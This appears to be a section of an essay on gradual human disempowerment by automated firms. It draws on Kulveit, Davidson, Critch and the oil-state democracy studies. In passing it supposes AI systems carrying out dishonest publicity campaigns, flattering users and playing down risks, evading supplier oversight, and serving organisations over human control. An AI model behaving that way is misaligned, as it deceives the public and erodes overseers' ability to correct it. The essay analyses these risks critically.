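These models are all old now, and current ones may refuse more often. In any case, the experiments cannot show how an automated firm's AI staff would behave, because that depends on what someone builds them to do. The more lasting lesson is that refusal in an AI system is a design choice, whereas a human employee has a conscience whether or not the employer wants one.

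If the companies that supply the models make that choice, the check could become stronger than it is today. A supplier that trained its model never to write fake letters from citizens would stop every customer from using it to produce them, including customers whose human staff would have agreed to write them. A legislature could require this of a handful of suppliers much more easily than it could get thousands of employees to refuse such work. The supplier could also have the model report serious crimes, although a model that misunderstood what it saw might report many innocent people.

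But a firm can choose which company supplies its AI. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) examines a world in which people pick the AI systems that act for them, so how far each type spreads depends on who adopts it. A firm planning a dishonest campaign has good reason to pick a system that will carry it out, and to switch if the first one refuses. It could also run a freely available model on its own computers, where the supplier couldn't see what it was doing. Competition between models may make this worse by rewarding those that win at the expense of the truth.

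A check that depends on suppliers is also easier to lose all at once. Ten thousand employees each have their own conscience, which a company cannot change overnight, but a supplier could change how every copy of its model behaves with a single update, perhaps under pressure from its largest customers.

### Better records

AI staff may also leave better evidence than people do. Human executives can agree on a plan over lunch and write nothing down. AI systems usually work by exchanging text, which a firm can store cheaply and a court can demand. If the tobacco companies had run on such systems, investigators might have found a complete record of the 1953 plan, including the alternatives the companies rejected.

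A firm can delete its logs every week unless the law forbids it, or instruct its systems to avoid certain words. A paralegal could defeat such a policy by photocopying documents, as Williams did with Brown & Williamson's, but an automated firm has no paralegal to do this. Even a complete record is useless until someone asks for it, and courts seldom order a company to hand over its files on a vague suspicion. Lawmakers could require firms to keep logs and let inspectors read them without waiting for a lawsuit. That would partly replace the whistleblower, provided the inspectors knew what to look for among millions of messages.

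### Human owners

An automated firm would still have human owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to humans who own capital, and that if they are paid, governments could tax their earnings. Economic power might become very concentrated, but humans would still hold it. Another commenter, under the post by Kulveit and colleagues, expected AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders, since companies today mostly act in their owners' interests.

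This is a reasonable answer to the fear that humans in general will lose control. It is less reassuring to a public that wants to restrain a company, because the owners profit from what the public wants to stop. Tobacco shareholders collected dividends throughout the industry's campaign. Shareholders are also a poor source of leaks, since most know very little about a company's daily operations. One participant in the discussion said they had "very little sense of what my current stocks are doing". Limited liability gives shareholders little reason to find out, because they normally cannot lose more than they invested.

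An owner who personally runs the firm knows what it is doing and can go to prison for it, but would be both the only potential witness and the main suspect.

### When the last employee leaves

A fully automated firm passes the first test for a difference in kind because it has no staff whose reluctance could limit a campaign. The production web could therefore run the same campaigns as today's companies without needing anyone's agreement, so Premise 2 of the objection fails in part.

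The answer is less clear for a firm that keeps a few people. Three directors can still refuse, quit or talk, and each of them knows more than most employees would. But the company can choose three people much more carefully than 3,000, and pay each of them far more to keep quiet. Since most companies will probably automate in stages, this check on them is likely to weaken for years before it disappears.

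The tests on remedies and reversal have a different result. Courts, regulators and voters could still act against an automated firm, and legislators could amend the laws that assume a human lobbyist or a guilty employee. A lack of evidence would make these remedies less effective. A later government could still repeal a law that the firm helped to pass.

The objector can accept all this and reply that the check human staff provided was never very effective. In the tobacco case it took 40 years to work, and millions of smokers died in the meantime. But outside scientists, rival firms and regulators had not shown the public what the companies knew, and nothing in an automated firm would disclose such things by default. A government could require a named person to approve every lobbying and publicity campaign, much as American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since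 2002. Courts could then hold that person responsible, but he or she would have strong reason to keep the firm's secrets.

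## Whether automated firms would still need the public

Companies try to persuade people because they need something from them. A supermarket needs customers, a factory needs workers, and almost every company needs a government that will tolerate it, which in a democracy depends partly on voters. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These needs give the public bargaining power, and an economy of automated firms could remove much of it even if the firms did no PR.

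### How dependence gives people power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy and the state serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Companies and governments also need people's work and cooperation to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

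In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. (One figure measures income and the other spending, so they overlap.) Most of the country's income therefore goes to people for their work, and households do most of its spending. The argument is that AI could undo this arrangement in steps:

1. AI does more and more work better or more cheaply than people, and companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't.
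2. People can no longer gain anything by withholding their work, and most of them lose the wages that made them valuable customers.
3. Firms earn more of their money from other firms, and governments collect more of their tax from AI profits.
4. Firms and governments then lose little by ignoring people, so strikes, boycotts and tax revolts stop working.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people still did the rest. The argument holds only if AI does nearly all of the rest too, which may take a long time or never happen.

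Many companies already sell nothing to households. A steelmaker sells to carmakers, for example, but a boycott of cars can still hurt it because the chain of customers ends with people. In the production web, the steel could go into robots that dig ore for more steel, so there would be no consumers at the end of the chain who could refuse to buy.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on shares or government payments but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse outcome, firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A family whose income doubled would still go hungry if food prices rose tenfold because data centres and factories had taken the farmland.

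### What this does to the objection

If automated firms needed nothing from the public, they would have no reason to pay for publicity or lobbying. The objector would then be right that the production web does not further disempower people through news, regulation and opinion. The objection to the scenario would still fail, because people would lose the power to change what firms do.

However, firms would probably keep lobbying even after they had replaced their customers and workers. A government could still shut them down, so they would want to keep officials and voters friendly. They might even spend more on this than companies do now, because they could no longer defend themselves by pointing to the jobs they provide. Publicity would become pointless only once no government could shut them down. Critch's DAOs follow roughly this course, first giving away houses and later no longer needing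 to appease anyone.

Lobbying is therefore a sign that the public still has some power. A company that spends $50 million fighting a bill must think the bill could pass. If companies suddenly stopped lobbying even though no law forbade it, that would be a sign that the public had lost this power.

### Oil states as a test

Some governments already depend less than others on their citizens. A rentier state gets much of its income from abroad, often by selling oil, so it has less need to tax its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence for their argument. If people have power because their government depends on them, people in rentier states should have less power.

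In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and measured its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of GDP. He then checked whether those exports predicted the country's score five years later, after allowing for its earlier score, average income, Muslim share of the population and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

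Countries that relied more on fuel exports became less democratic. The estimated loss was 1.5 points on the democracy scale for a country as reliant as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s, with fuel exports worth about 45% of GDP. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This difference fits the dependence argument because, as Ross notes, farming employs many more people for the same value of exports and brings the state less money.

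Ross's tests of why oil makes countries less democratic were less conclusive and left most of the effect unexplained. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic, as the argument predicts. But when Ross added taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17%. Adding government spending, which rulers can use to buy support, reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%.

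Comparing countries can also mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he used a method of this kind, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred their criticism on this problem. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they collected data from as far back as 1800 and followed countries over time. They looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight and improve in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo concluded that resource wealth does not generally make countries less democratic.

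Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 worth of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth.

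Andersen and Ross think the difference depends on who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Haber and Menaldo's data therefore combine about 175 years when governments mostly did not control the oil money with about 30 years when they did.

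Andersen and Ross also object to comparing oil states only with their own past. Oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without much oil democratized further and faster, so the oil states' progress does not show that oil is harmless.

The timing is the best evidence here for the dependence argument. Several countries had been producing oil for decades, but oil seems to have held back democracy only after their governments could fund themselves with it. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove this was the cause. The size of the effect is also uncertain. About $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

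Established democracies seem to cope much better with oil. Norway, Britain and the United States found a great deal of it and stayed democratic, and Andersen and Ross cite research in which oil helped autocracies survive but had no average effect on democracies. Ross's model predicted that a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their peers. This evidence is encouraging if automated firms first become important in rich democracies.

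An oil state still needs its people for nearly everything except selling oil. Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP in 1995, so most of its economy depended on other work. Even a ruler who needs no taxes needs soldiers, doctors and clerks, and many such rulers spend heavily to keep their citizens content. Automated firms and an automated state could do without people more completely than any oil state has. The evidence from oil states makes it plausible that a government that needs its people less will resist their demands more easily, but it cannot show whether a democracy would survive if it hardly needed them.

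### Whom the influence would serve

Corporate influence today mainly serves a company's owners and managers, and this could remain true after the company automates, as long as its AI systems follow instructions. Tom Davidson makes this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that most people could lose power once nobody needs their work, but he does not see how the people at the top would lose theirs.

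Davidson thinks that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If AI systems were obedient and truthful, these people would have excellent advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control. They would also be few enough to make a deal, so he sees no reason for them to compete until they had all lost power. He expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. He estimates that a future in which AI does as it is told and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

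If Davidson is right, Critch's ending becomes less likely, because owners also need air and water. But the public would be hardly any better off politically, because it would have lost its power to, say, a few hundred people and would depend on their goodwill.

Jan Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that people can keep formal power long after they have lost real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has any real say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks the head of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. He expects governments and companies to use AI systems that serve the organisation rather than its leader. If a government's AI obeyed the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would fight that. If the AI served the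 state as a whole, the humans in office might approve whatever it proposed.

Davidson asked why leaders would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Another commenter pointed out that British kings were forced to give up power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. The kings' opponents could force them because they had money and soldiers. A public that had lost its economic and military importance could not threaten the owners of automated firms in the same way.

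Davidson also expects shareholders to keep receiving an income. Kulveit answers that shares are worth something only while a state enforces their owners' rights, and Davidson replies that this is already true. That dependence on the state matters less today, though, because someone who loses their savings can usually go back to work. In an economy that has no use for human workers, a person living entirely on dividends could not recover if their shares were confiscated.

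Davidson is more convincing about the people at the top, who have strong reasons to watch for a loss of control and the means to prevent it. But the objection is about the public, and he and Kulveit largely agree there.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. People may prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and companies may stop selling a truthful version because it makes them look bad. Executives who believed their own marketing could then lose control without warning from their advisers. He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still thought it fairly unlikely because the companies' own staff would want accurate answers.

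### Whether competition would eliminate generous firms

An owner who wants to look after people might still fail if firms that spend money on people lose out to firms that do not. Christiano's example about savings suggests that competition can be much gentler than this.

Suppose most people save and reinvest 99% of their income, one person saves only 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. Christiano says the lower saver's share of the economy falls by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is even smaller. While everyone else's wealth grows 10,000-fold, the lower saver's grows by a factor of

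10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

The lower saver spends 5% of their income each year, while everyone else spends 1%, and ends up with 69% of their original share. By then, their yearly spending is about 345 times their whole income at the start. An owner who spent a few per cent of a firm's income on other people would be in the same position, and competition would not come close to eliminating the firm.

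The result depends on what share of its profit the firm spends. Suppose two steelmakers both sell steel at $500 a tonne and make a profit of $50 a tonne. One reinvests all of its profit, while the other spends $20 a tonne on keeping the local water clean and reinvests the remaining $30. Keeping the water clean costs only 4% of the price of the steel but 40% of the profit, so the cleaner firm grows at 60% of its rival's rate. By the time the rival has grown 10,000-fold, the cleaner firm has grown only about 250-fold, and its size relative to the rival has fallen by more than 97%.

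A government could remove this disadvantage by making both firms pay for clean water. That would work within one country, but in version 1c of Critch's story other countries attract the firms with looser rules. The cleaner steelmaker could also survive as a small part of a huge economy, since it would still be 250 times its original size. Its ability to keep protecting anyone would depend on whether its much larger rivals could buy or seize the land, energy and water it needed.

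### What a public without leverage could still undo

Davidson thinks people can deal with a gradual loss of power as it happens, because they will understand the problem better once it has begun, can use AI to help solve it, and will be more motivated to stop it as it gets worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible. Davidson's argument is strongest early on, while firms still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Later, people could desperately want change but have nothing to bargain with. A few power station engineers might still be able to halt the economy by striking, but a firm could easily afford to buy off such a small group.

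People could still vote for a government that promised to repeal a bad law. This works as long as officials and police, or the AI systems that replace them, obey the winner. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones meant. A government that no longer needed its citizens would also lose less by taking away their rights.

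Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would keep people fed, but it would not restore their bargaining power, because they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Davidson suggests giving everyone money to invest and passing a law that lets them spend only the returns. This would give them an income that did not require a new political decision every year. But a government could still seize the investments, and people would find it hard to resist if they had nothing it needed.

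Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI system that argues for their interests. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help but not be enough, because companies and governments would have such systems too. A person who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human and can be outwitted. Kulveit expects the company would win if the person had a cheap AI system and the company had the most powerful one available. The company's systems could also follow a single strategy, while the citizens' systems would represent a million people with different wishes. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in reasoning ability affect such bargaining.

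Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to increasing its citizens' power. They would have to secure it while existing governments still needed them, because a government that did not need them would have little reason to agree.

Reversal also becomes harder as people lose the skills to manage without automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over the work. Suppose a town hands its water supply to an automated firm. In the first year, the town could vote to end the contract and return to its old waterworks. After twenty years, the pumps would have rusted and the engineers retired, so ending the contract would leave the town without water.
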